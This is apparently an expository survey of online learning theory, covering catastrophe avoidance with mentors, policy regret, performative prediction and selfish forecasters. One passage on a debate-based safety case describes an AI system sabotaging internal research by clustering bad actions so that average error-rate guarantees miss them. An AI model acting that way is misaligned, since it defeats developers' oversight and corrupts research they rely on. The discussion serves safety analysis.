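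Without an adviser, the learner may have to act to find out what is safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which this can't work. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. In a second world, the actions' effects are swapped. The learner can't tell which world it is in before it first acts, so whatever rule it uses, its expected regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them.

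Standard results on learning by trial exclude errors that cannot be undone by assuming that losses are bounded, that the environment starts afresh after each attempt, or that the learner can get from any situation to any other (Liaw and Plaut, 2025, *Learning When Not to Learn*). Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. This is harmless in a simulation that restarts, but not when the learner controls a spacecraft.

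If losses have no limit, one trial can outweigh all the others. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees a case and either abstains or acts. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can earn an arbitrarily negative reward. The reward for acting can fall by up to L for each unit of distance from a familiar case. If extreme cases are so common that this distance is infinite on average, any rule that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward functions.

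### Making the total risk vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the game instead of by the sum of its losses. In each round, the learner sees a case, such as the day's weather and the planned route, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy, a rule that assigns an action to every case. When the learner asks, it finds out the mentor's action for the current case and takes it.

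The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. This holds even if the risks in different rounds are not independent, because each payoff is already conditional on having survived so far. The learner's regret is

(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

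If the mentor would survive all T rounds with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues require the expected regret to tend to zero as T grows, without dividing it by T. They also require that the learner ask the mentor for help in a share of rounds that tends to zero, since a learner that always asked would have no regret but would never become independent.

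The learner sees only the mentor's answers, never the payoffs. This is realistic because people usually learn whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.5, so will a learner with no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

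### Why a mentor is not enough

Answers about past cases are useful only if they reveal something about new ones. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the learner faces case *x* and copies what the mentor did in another case, *x′*. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what the mentor's action for *x* would have given it by at most

L × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

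where L is a constant. Even with this assumption, they prove that any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can have an expected regret that tends to 1. The mentor is then certain to avoid catastrophe, and the learner is almost certain to cause it.

In the proof, each case is a random point between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The range is divided into *f* sections of equal length. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly dangerous. The dangerous action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1/(2*f*) in the middle. The risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalization, but an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

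If the learner asks 100 times in a million rounds and *f* is 10,000, it never asks in at least 99% of the sections. In those sections, it chooses the dangerous action half the time on average, or about 495,000 times. Each dangerous choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and these risks add up to about 12.4. The learner's chance of survival is therefore e^(−12.4), about 4 in a million.

The number of sections, *f*, must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask about every section. With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the learner would survive with a probability of at least 0.61 even if it were always wrong. Plaut and colleagues set *f* to about the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of rounds, which works whenever the share of rounds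 in which the learner asks a question tends to zero.

### When asking a mentor works

The counterexample depends on a mentor whose policy can vary independently across more and more sections. Plaut and colleagues exclude such mentors to prove a positive result. They assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in an ordinary prediction game, where mistakes are harmless.

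One standard measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. If this number is finite, the result holds for every sequence of cases. Another measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases to which policies in the class can give every combination of yes-or-no answers. Policies of the form "fly if the gusts are below a certain speed" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing cases closer and closer to the unknown limit. For classes like this, the result requires each case to be partly random, so that an opponent can't choose it exactly.

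For two possible actions, the algorithm combines exponential weights with a test for unfamiliar cases:

1. Before the first round, make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each a weight of 1.
2. In a randomly chosen share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
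4. Look for the most similar recorded case in which the mentor took that action. If even that case is too different from the current one, ask the mentor and record the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Exponential weights limit how often the learner's action differs from the mentor's. The similarity test limits the damage when the two differ, because the mentor once took the learner's action in a similar case. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds errs 1% of the time, but if each mistake adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most 0.1%. The learner can therefore learn from experience without predicting every one of the mentor's actions correctly.

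The guarantee weakens quickly as *n*, the number of features that describe a case, increases. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, over *T* rounds the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2)). For a million rounds, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 with questions in 10% of rounds when there is one feature, and 0.52 with questions in 72% of rounds when there are ten. The omitted factors can make the actual bounds much worse.

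The learner doesn't need to know L, but it must measure how similar two cases are, which is the hardest requirement to meet in many applications. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3.1-millimetre one, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the two would have to count as very different under the measure.

### Actions that determine later situations

In the model so far, the mentor and the learner face the same sequence of cases. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows each action to affect the next state, and the learner must also earn rewards. The mentor and the learner start in the same state but then follow separate paths, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the mentor reaches a state where the reward is always 1 and the learner reaches one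 where it is always 0, the learner's regret is close to T.

The proof has three steps, each showing that solving an easier problem is enough to solve a harder one. First, a learner that does well when it sees the right answer in every round can be adapted to see it only in randomly chosen rounds. Second, if this adapted learner also asks about unfamiliar cases, it avoids catastrophe. Third, any learner that avoids catastrophe under all risks that satisfy local generalization also gets almost as much reward as the mentor. This is because leaving the path the mentor would have taken is, roughly speaking, one of these catastrophes. If the total probability of leaving it is δ, the learner loses at most about Tδ in expected reward over T rounds, because the reward in each round is at most 1. The average loss per round is therefore at most about δ, which tends to zero.

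Both the regret and the number of questions now grow like T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, the learner would ask about 3% of the time with one feature and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because computing the list of policies takes a lot of computation. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

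### Pessimistic learners and the priors they need

A learner can use a prior instead of a measure of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian learner that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. In each round, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. If the lowest expected reward is zero for every policy, it defers to a mentor. It also tends to defer when the mentor would do better according to a model of the world and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its current beliefs.

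The learner's caution comes from models that resemble Goodman's predictor G, which agrees with induction until a certain date. For any event E that has never happened, one model is a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. No evidence from before E can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the learner considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The learner then does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

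1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*)

where *w* is the prior probability of the true model. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a guarantee of 95% requires β to be 0.9999995. A period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the true model's probability and make a lower β sufficient.

Nobody has to describe E in advance, as long as checking whether it has happened doesn't take too much computation. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a learner this cautious also avoids unprecedented improvements.

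In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's learner does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers, but they don't prove how quickly this happens. The result requires a prior that gives positive probability to the true world and to the mentor's actual policy. A prior that covers all computable worlds would make this a mild assumption, but then no program could run the learner exactly.

Kosoy does prove a regret bound, but under stronger assumptions. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an adviser's behaviour, and one of them is true. There are finitely many states and actions. The adviser never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner takes an action on its own only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. Otherwise it lets the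 adviser decide. This rule resembles acting only when all the predictors that have never erred agree.

Kosoy's learner can eventually come close to the best possible policy even if the adviser rarely acts optimally. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner will nearly match the mentor. But Kosoy's regret bound grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, while the bound for exponential weights grows only slowly with the size of the pool of predictors.

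### Restricting average guarantees to low stakes

Some AI safety researchers explicitly limit their average-case guarantees to settings that can tolerate errors. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to expected utility, and *k* the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that has the intended aims, to be of order

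ρ*k*√T

With *k* = 10 and 10,000 decisions, this is 1,000ρ, so the goal is meaningful only if a single decision affects much less than a thousandth of the total value at stake. Christiano adds that low-stakes situations can still be very risky, because harm may build up through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe to use for research inside the company. The developer would train the system through debates between AI models and run it in an isolated data centre that is reset after each task. The argument limits the system's error rate, so it also needs a separate claim that errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm. To rule out sabotaged research, for example, the developer would have to show that effective sabotage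 requires a certain number of bad actions and that the system is unlikely to take that many during one task.

An average error rate gives only limited support to that last step. Suppose a task involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The system then makes one error per task on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a task is about 1 in 9 million. If they cluster, as they might when a system is trying to do harm, the chance could be up to 1 in 10 with the same average.

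Buhl and colleagues say that their argument works only in low-stakes settings. When a few errors are enough to cause a disaster, the claim that the setting tolerates errors is false by definition, and retraining the system after it errs is too late. They also don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, even in low-stakes settings.

### What a user can do

If a decision is divisible, the user can limit how much depends on it. An investor who uses ten predictors for 10,000 decisions and risks at most 0.47% of her initial capital on each can fall behind the best predictor by at most half of that capital. Smaller stakes also reduce her potential gains, and if the best predictor itself loses money, that loss is added to her shortfall. Indivisible decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, can't be limited in this way.

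Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar cases allows higher stakes, but it takes the mentor's time, and the user has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. If cases differ in many ways, the user may have to ask about most of them. If no mentor is available, the user may be able to abstain. In a game of T rounds, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains in every case farther than ln T from the familiar ones, which is 9.2 units when T is 10,000. In closer cases, it acts unless results in similar cases have already shown that acting does harm. The user therefore has to accept some mistakes in the closer cases and forgo any gains from acting in the farther ones.

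That loss is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose every case lies at distance T, and the reward for acting is either 1 in every case or 1 − LT in every case. With L = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, a single trial loses 9,999 if acting is harmful, while never acting forgoes 10,000 if acting is safe. So no rule can keep its regret small in both situations.

The remaining option is to make assumptions about the world, such as that the truth is on a finite list of hypotheses. The guarantee then no longer holds for every possible course of events. Mentors don't remove the need for such assumptions, because their answers are useful only if they carry over to new cases. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, the assumption that similar cases have similar safe actions, a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the cases are partly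 random. But this assumption is itself inductive, so Schurz could not use it to answer Hume.

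## Handling outcomes that depend on whom one follows

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the predictors on the outcomes that actually occurred. This is the right comparison for weather forecasts, because the weather doesn't depend on which forecaster the learner follows. But if a large fund follows one analyst and its purchases move prices, following another analyst would have led to different prices, so the other analysts' records show only how they did while the fund was following someone else.

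### Predictors that fail when followed

The simplest case is a pool of what Schurz calls systematic deceivers. Thorn and Schurz define them as clairvoyants who forecast as badly as possible whenever the learner favours them, and perfectly otherwise. Suppose it rains every day and the pool consists of two deceivers, A and B. The learner follows the leader, and copies A when they are tied.

| Day | Errors so far (A, B) | Learner copies | A forecasts | B forecasts | Learner's total errors |
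|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | dry | rain | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | B | rain | dry | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | A | dry | rain | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | B | rain | dry | 4 |

After 1,000 days, each deceiver has made 500 errors and the learner has made 1,000. Following the leader also fails when an opponent chooses the outcomes, but here the weather is perfectly regular and only the predictors react.

Switching less readily does not help. If the learner stays with A until B has made five fewer errors than A, A keeps making errors until then, and B starts making them after the switch. Schurz states in *Meta-Induction* (2020) that no rule that copies one favourite at a time can be optimal in every environment. He gives the stock market during a bubble as an example of such deception.

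Weighted rules do much better. Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with the learning rate for two predictors and 1,000 days, and whichever deceiver has more weight forecasts badly. On odd days the weights are equal, so the learner forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.5. On even days the deceiver that was right the day before has 51.9% of the weight and is now wrong, so the learner loses 0.519. The learner's total loss is 509, and its regret against either deceiver is about 9, within the bound of 18.6. The bound holds regardless of why the predictors make their forecasts.

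However, A made 500 errors with a learner who favoured it only half the time. If the learner had followed A throughout, A would have been wrong on all 1,000 days. So the learner lost 9 more than A did, but 491 less than it would have lost by following A. Here the ordinary comparison makes the learner look worse than it is, but in other cases it hides a very large loss.

### Regret against what would have happened

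Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that takes such reactions into account. In this literature, an adversary is whatever determines the losses, and it need not be hostile. An adaptive adversary may react to the learner's past choices, while an oblivious one, such as the weather, does not.

Let fₜ(x₁, ..., xₜ) be the loss in round t for a learner who has made the choices x₁ to xₜ. With an oblivious adversary, only the last of these choices matters. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the learner's actual choices, its ordinary regret against always choosing *y* is

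sum over t of [fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ₋₁, *y*)]

and its policy regret is

sum over t of [fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ) − fₜ(*y*, ..., *y*)]

If the learner randomises, both are expected values. The first term is the same in each formula. The second term of ordinary regret keeps the learner's real history and changes only the current choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that this describes a peculiar situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it compares the learner with a course of action that the learner could have taken. The two regrets are equal when the adversary is oblivious.

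For the two deceivers and 1,000 days, the measures give very different results:

| Learner | Learner's loss | Ordinary regret against A | Policy regret against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the leader | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Exponential weights | 509 | 9 | −491 |

### Making the competitors look bad

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by reducing its own losses or by increasing the losses that the regret formula assigns to its competitors. Suppose an employer can plan each week's shifts with program *a* or program *b*. If she uses *a* one week, so many employees quit that the next week's plan fails completely, whichever program she uses. Program *b* has no such effect, and neither program causes any other loss.

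If she uses *a* for 1,000 weeks, her total loss is 999. Her ordinary regret against *b* is zero, because *b* would also have failed in any week that followed a week with *a*. Her policy regret is 999, because she would have lost nothing by using *b* from the start. A rule that settles on *a* therefore has no ordinary regret against *b*, but in the words of Arora and colleagues, it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

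The adversary can also cause harm by reacting to how often the learner uses each option. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that repeats the calculations of Exp3, the version of exponential weights for learners who see only the losses of their own choices. In each round, the adversary sets each option's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 gives that option. Exp3 ends up choosing all the options about equally often, so with ten options it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If a learner always chose the same option, its average loss would tend to zero, because the adversary's calculations would shift probability away from an option that keeps incurring losses.

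### Why no rule can always have low policy regret

No learner can guarantee that its average policy regret tends to zero against every adaptive adversary. An adversary that reacts only to the learner's first choice is enough to prove this.

Take any rule, and let *y* be a first choice that it makes with some positive probability *p*. The adversary sets the losses as follows:

- In round 1, every choice has a loss of 0.
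- In every later round, every choice has a loss of 1 if the first choice was *y*, and a loss of 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected total loss is *p*(T − 1). Anyone who had always made some other choice would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least *p*(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. If the learner picks one of ten predictors at random, at least one of them has a probability of 0.1 or more of being picked, so the learner's policy regret over 1,000 rounds can be at least 99.9. If its first choice involves no randomness, *p* is 1 and the policy regret can be at least 999.

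The ordinary regret in this example is zero because, after the first round, all choices have the same loss given what the learner has already done, so no competitor ever does better. The same is true of a trap, in the sense of the previous section, once the learner is in it. The learner can't leave, and ordinary regret is calculated as if every competitor were in the trap too.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, give a version in which trying both actions causes the harm. One predictor always recommends action 0 and the other always recommends action 1. Neither incurs any loss as long as the learner keeps to its first action, but once the learner switches, both lose 1 in every remaining round. Any sensible learner soon tries both actions, and so does far worse than one that kept to either. Poland and Hutter therefore compare the learner with what a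 predictor could achieve if it took over in the learner's current situation. After the switch, every predictor does equally badly from there. This comparison makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee no longer covers the damage the learner has already done.

### Adversaries with short memories

Low policy regret is possible if losses depend only on the learner's recent choices. Arora and colleagues call an adversary *m*-memory-bounded if each loss depends only on the learner's current choice and the *m* choices before it. For a fee for changing suppliers, *m* = 1, because the fee depends only on whether this month's supplier is the same as last month's.

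A standard example with *m* = 1 is an opponent who plays "tit for tat" in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the learner loses 0.25 if both cooperate, 0.75 if both defect, 0 if only the learner defects and 1 if only the opponent defects. The opponent cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always cooperates loses 250, and one who always defects loses about 749.

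In any single round, though, the learner's loss is 0.25 lower if it defects than if it cooperates, whatever the opponent does. A learner that evaluates each choice by its immediate loss will therefore learn to defect. Poland and Hutter observe that the learner has to evaluate cooperation over at least two rounds to detect its benefit.

The batching method of Arora and colleagues does this for any adversary with a limited memory. It takes an ordinary algorithm, such as Exp3, and slows it down:

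1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds each, where τ is larger than *m*.
2. At the start of a block, let the algorithm make one choice, and repeat that choice in every round of the block.
3. At the end of the block, tell the algorithm only the average loss over the block.
4. Let the algorithm update its weights as if a single round had passed, and start the next block.

With blocks of 30 rounds, a learner who switches from defecting to cooperating against tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and 0.25 in each of the other 29, an average of 0.275. A learner who switches back to defecting loses nothing in the first round and 0.75 in each of the others, an average of 0.725. The algorithm now rates cooperating as better.

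The proof follows the same reasoning. After the first *m* rounds of a block, everything the adversary remembers is a repetition of the current choice, so the losses are the same as if the learner had made that choice from the beginning. Only the first *m* rounds of each block can be misleading, by at most 1 each. There are T/τ blocks, so the total error from this source is at most T*m*/τ. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then

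policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + T*m*/τ + τ

The last term covers an incomplete block at the end. Long blocks reduce the error from misleading rounds but leave the algorithm fewer blocks to learn from. For algorithms whose regret grows like √J, the first term grows like √(Tτ). The best compromise is then a block length of order T^(1/3), which gives a bound that grows like T^(2/3).

Arora and colleagues use a bound of √(7JK ln K) for Exp3, where K is the number of options. With ten options, a memory of one round and blocks of 30, the policy regret over a million rounds is at most about 102,900, or 0.103 per round. For Exp3's ordinary regret, the same bound gives 12,700, or 0.013 per round. Lowering the policy regret bound to 0.010 per round takes a billion rounds and blocks of 300. Over only 1,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 1,000 and guarantees nothing. Longer memories weaken the bound. With a memory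 of ten rounds (*m* = 10), the best block length for a million rounds is about 135, and the bound rises to 0.22 per round.

The learner doesn't have to know the adversary's memory length *m* exactly, but the guarantee fails if the learner's blocks are shorter than *m*. Poland and Hutter avoid guessing *m* by letting the blocks keep growing. The learner's average loss then approaches its target only at a rate of T^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, it would take ten billion rounds to come within 0.1 of the target.

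*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) restricts the size of the adversary's reaction instead of its memory. The adversary may remember everything, but its total reaction to the learner's history over T rounds must be at most on the order of √T. This rules out the adversary used in the impossibility proof, whose reaction to the first choice adds up to about T. It can also rule out a simple charge for switching, which needs only one round of memory but may change the losses abruptly. Which restriction is more realistic depends on whether the learner faces small, lasting reactions or large, brief ones.

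### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A learner can have low policy regret but high ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. Against tit for tat, defecting in any round lowers that round's loss by 0.25, so the learner's ordinary regret relative to "always defect" is 0.25 times the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A learner who always cooperates therefore has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 250 after 1,000 rounds. To keep ordinary regret low, the learner must defect almost always, and it then loses about 0.5 more per round than if it had always cooperated.

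*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a general theorem of this kind. On some sequences, every course of play that does well by one measure does badly by the other. The paper's example uses payoffs instead of losses. If the learner's last two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does next. A learner that always takes the same action earns 1/2 per round, but in each round the other action would have earned 1.

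The example doesn't quite work with exactly these payoffs, because a learner that takes each action twice in a row (0, 0, 1, 1 and so on) does well by both measures. It earns 1 and 0 alternately, which also averages 1/2. Setting the payoff for departing at 0.8 instead of 1 removes this exception, so the theorem still holds.

The 2018 paper also shows that this conflict disappears when both players use algorithms with low ordinary regret that change their behaviour only gradually. Both players then have low policy regret too. Exponential weights and Exp3 are gradual enough, but tit for tat isn't, because it reverses its behaviour after a single move. However, this version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last *m* choices, where *m* must be much smaller than √T (far below 100 in a game of 10,000 rounds). The result therefore doesn't show how the opponent would have behaved if the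 learner had acted differently from the start.

Better rates are possible if the opponent reacts according to a fixed rule that the learner can discover. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games in which the learner sees only part of the situation, as a self-driving car does among human drivers. In each of T episodes, the opponent's behaviour depends on the learner's last *m* policies. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment and the opponent's reactions that are consistent with the data so far. It chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models and keeps to it for many episodes, unless the data refute that model first.

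The policy regret then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The improvement depends on three substantial assumptions: the opponent's rule does not change over time, similar policies provoke similar reactions, and the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden situation. The batching method needs none of these and allows the losses to change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the adversary's memory is short.

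### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts can also affect outcomes when there is no opponent. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Some forecasts bring about the outcome they predict, and others prevent it. For example, if a traffic app reports that a bridge is clear, drivers may head there and congest it.

Suppose an agency publishes a weekly probability that petrol stations will run out of fuel. A higher forecast makes more drivers fill their tanks, which makes a shortage more likely. If the agency publishes *p*, the chance of a shortage is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The pool contains three predictors, which always forecast 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The table gives their average squared losses for each forecast the agency might publish.

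| Published forecast | Chance of a shortage | Loss of "always 0" | Loss of "always 0.5" | Loss of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Whichever predictor the agency follows has the best record. If it starts by following the pessimist, there are shortages in nine weeks out of ten, and the optimist's forecasts look terrible. An agency that started with the optimist would find the opposite. Neither agency's records would give it a reason to switch predictors.

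A published forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, since it leads to a shortage half the time. Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would have been better given the outcomes it brings about. The agency's expected ordinary regret against each of the other two predictors is therefore negative. But its policy regret against "always 0" is 0.15 per week, or 150 over 1,000 weeks, because publishing 0 would have made the outcomes easier to predict.

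Minimising policy regret does not solve the agency's problem either, as long as the loss measures only accuracy. Publishing 1 every week is as accurate as publishing 0, but it causes nine times as many shortages. If the agency cares about shortages, it has to include them in the loss.

### How to tell whether outcomes react

A user can first ask whether anyone who influences the outcome can see the forecast or its effects. Rain doesn't depend on a forecast, and a private investor with a few hundred shares rarely moves a price. A large fund does move prices, and a forecast that millions of drivers read affects traffic. If the user can run the rule before publishing or acting on its forecasts, a clear difference between those results and the results afterward suggests that the forecasts affect the outcome, although conditions may have changed in the meantime.

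Another sign is that predictors get worse when the user starts to follow them. The two deceivers are always wrong when the learner copies them and always right otherwise. But a decline after a switch isn't enough evidence, because a learner tends to switch to a predictor after a lucky run, and the predictor's results would usually get worse anyway.

To rule out luck, the user can choose at random whom to follow in some rounds and compare each predictor's losses when followed with its losses when not followed. If a predictor errs about half the time, and its errors in different rounds are independent, 200 rounds of each kind are enough to distinguish a difference of 10 percentage points from chance. The comparison also shows whether predictors' records when not followed are a good guide to how they would do if followed. Poland and Hutter consider such records so unreliable in reactive environments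 that their algorithm learns only from the predictor it is currently following.

Random choices that last a single round reveal only immediate reactions. To find delayed ones, the user can keep each random choice for a block of rounds and check whether losses change systematically after the first few. Against tit for tat, the loss from defecting rises from 0 to 0.75 after one round. How long losses take to settle also roughly indicates the length of the adversary's memory, and so how long the blocks in the batching method need to be. If all predictors' losses rise after one choice, as they do when the employer uses program *a*, that choice may be making conditions worse for all of them.

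These tests work only if the user can provoke the reaction more than once. They can't detect an adversary that reacts only to the first choice, because each user makes only one first choice. The only evidence would come from other users in similar circumstances who made a different first choice.

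## Handling predictors that work for a good record

A regret bound applies to the forecasts that predictors publish, even if the predictors don't believe them. Predictors that gain customers or influence from a good record have a reason to publish whatever they expect will help that record. The bound still holds for the published forecasts, but the learner may do much worse than it would have with the predictors' real opinions.

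### Why absolute loss rewards exaggeration

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study forecasters who want as much weight as possible. After each round, the learner multiplies a forecaster's weight by 1 − η × loss, so a forecaster maximises her expected weight by minimising her expected loss. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.49 and reports *p*. Under absolute loss, she expects to lose

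0.49(1 − *p*) + 0.51*p* = 0.49 + 0.02*p*

This is smallest at *p* = 0, so she reports that rain is impossible. If a second forecaster is certain of rain and reports 1, the two forecasters' beliefs average 0.745, but the learner receives only a 0 and a 1, which give it no reason to favour either outcome.

Squared loss removes the incentive to exaggerate. For a forecaster who believes *b* and reports *p*, the expected loss is

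*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²

so honesty is best, and a misreport costs the square of its size. A loss under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs is called a proper scoring rule. Logarithmic loss is another example. Absolute loss is not proper for probabilities, though it does reward an honest median when the forecast is a quantity such as megawatts. Under a proper rule, even forecasters who collude cannot raise their total expected weight by lying.

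Exponential weights do not quite reward a forecaster for reporting her true belief, because they multiply her weight by e^(−η × loss) instead. With squared loss and η = 1/2, a forecaster who believes 0.2 maximises her expected weight by reporting about 0.15. At η = 0.14, she would report 0.186.

If a learner who cares about absolute error calculates the weights from a proper rule, this keeps forecasters honest, but the weights no longer track the losses the learner wants to minimise. Suppose the weights depend on squared loss. For 800 rounds, A always forecasts 0.5, B always forecasts 0 and C always forecasts 1, while an opponent chooses outcomes that make B and C wrong in alternate rounds. All three have an absolute loss of 400, but A's squared loss is 200 and the others' is 400. In the next 100 rounds, A is always wrong, B is always right and C forecasts 0.5. A still has more weight than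 B at the end, so the learner loses at least 0.5 in every round, a total of at least 450, while B loses 400. In longer games of the same form, the learner still loses at least 0.056 more per round than B. With honest forecasts and exponential weights based on absolute loss, the regret over the 900 rounds could not have exceeded 22.2.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Rules that tolerate some lying have it too, under mild conditions on how the best report varies with belief. So no natural algorithm of this kind has vanishing regret in absolute loss. For yes-or-no decisions, their best rule that gives forecasters no reason to lie loses at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times as much as the best forecaster in the long run. If the learner can issue probabilities, the factor is 2.62. Ordinary weighted majority voting has a factor of 2 when forecasters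 are honest, but at least 4 when they exaggerate.

These are worst cases. In simulations with ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, Roughgarden and Schrijvers found that rules that give forecasters no reason to misreport lost only about 2% more than the best forecaster. The standard rule lost 15% to 20% more when forecasters exaggerated their reports.

### Honest reports and vanishing regret

Forecasters' incentives improve if the learner measures its own performance by a proper loss. But squared loss alone does not ensure honest reports if forecasters care about their share of the total weight, which determines their influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and all the others report 0. If it rains, the others lose weight, so each unit of her weight gives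 her a larger share. She therefore cares more about doing well when it rains. With three forecasters, equal initial weights and η = 1/2, reporting 0.53 instead of 0.5 raises her expected share from 38.55% to 38.57%.

Their solution, Weighted-Score Update, changes the shares directly:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The new shares add up to 1 without rescaling. Each forecaster's new share falls linearly with her own loss, so she maximises her expected share by minimising her expected loss. Under a proper rule, she does this by reporting what she believes. The learner's regret is at most 2√(T ln K), or 96 for ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds. This is almost three times the bound of 33.9 for exponential weights, but the bound per round also tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

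Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on a contest run by FiveThirtyEight, a US website that published election and sports forecasts. In the 2018–19 American football season, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast all 267 games. On random groups of these 302, the honest rule did almost exactly as well as the standard rule that multiplies weights by 1 − η × loss. Exponential weights did better than both. Every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiment compares how well the learner does under each rule only when reports don't change. It doesn't measure how much forecasters would have distorted their reports under the other rules.

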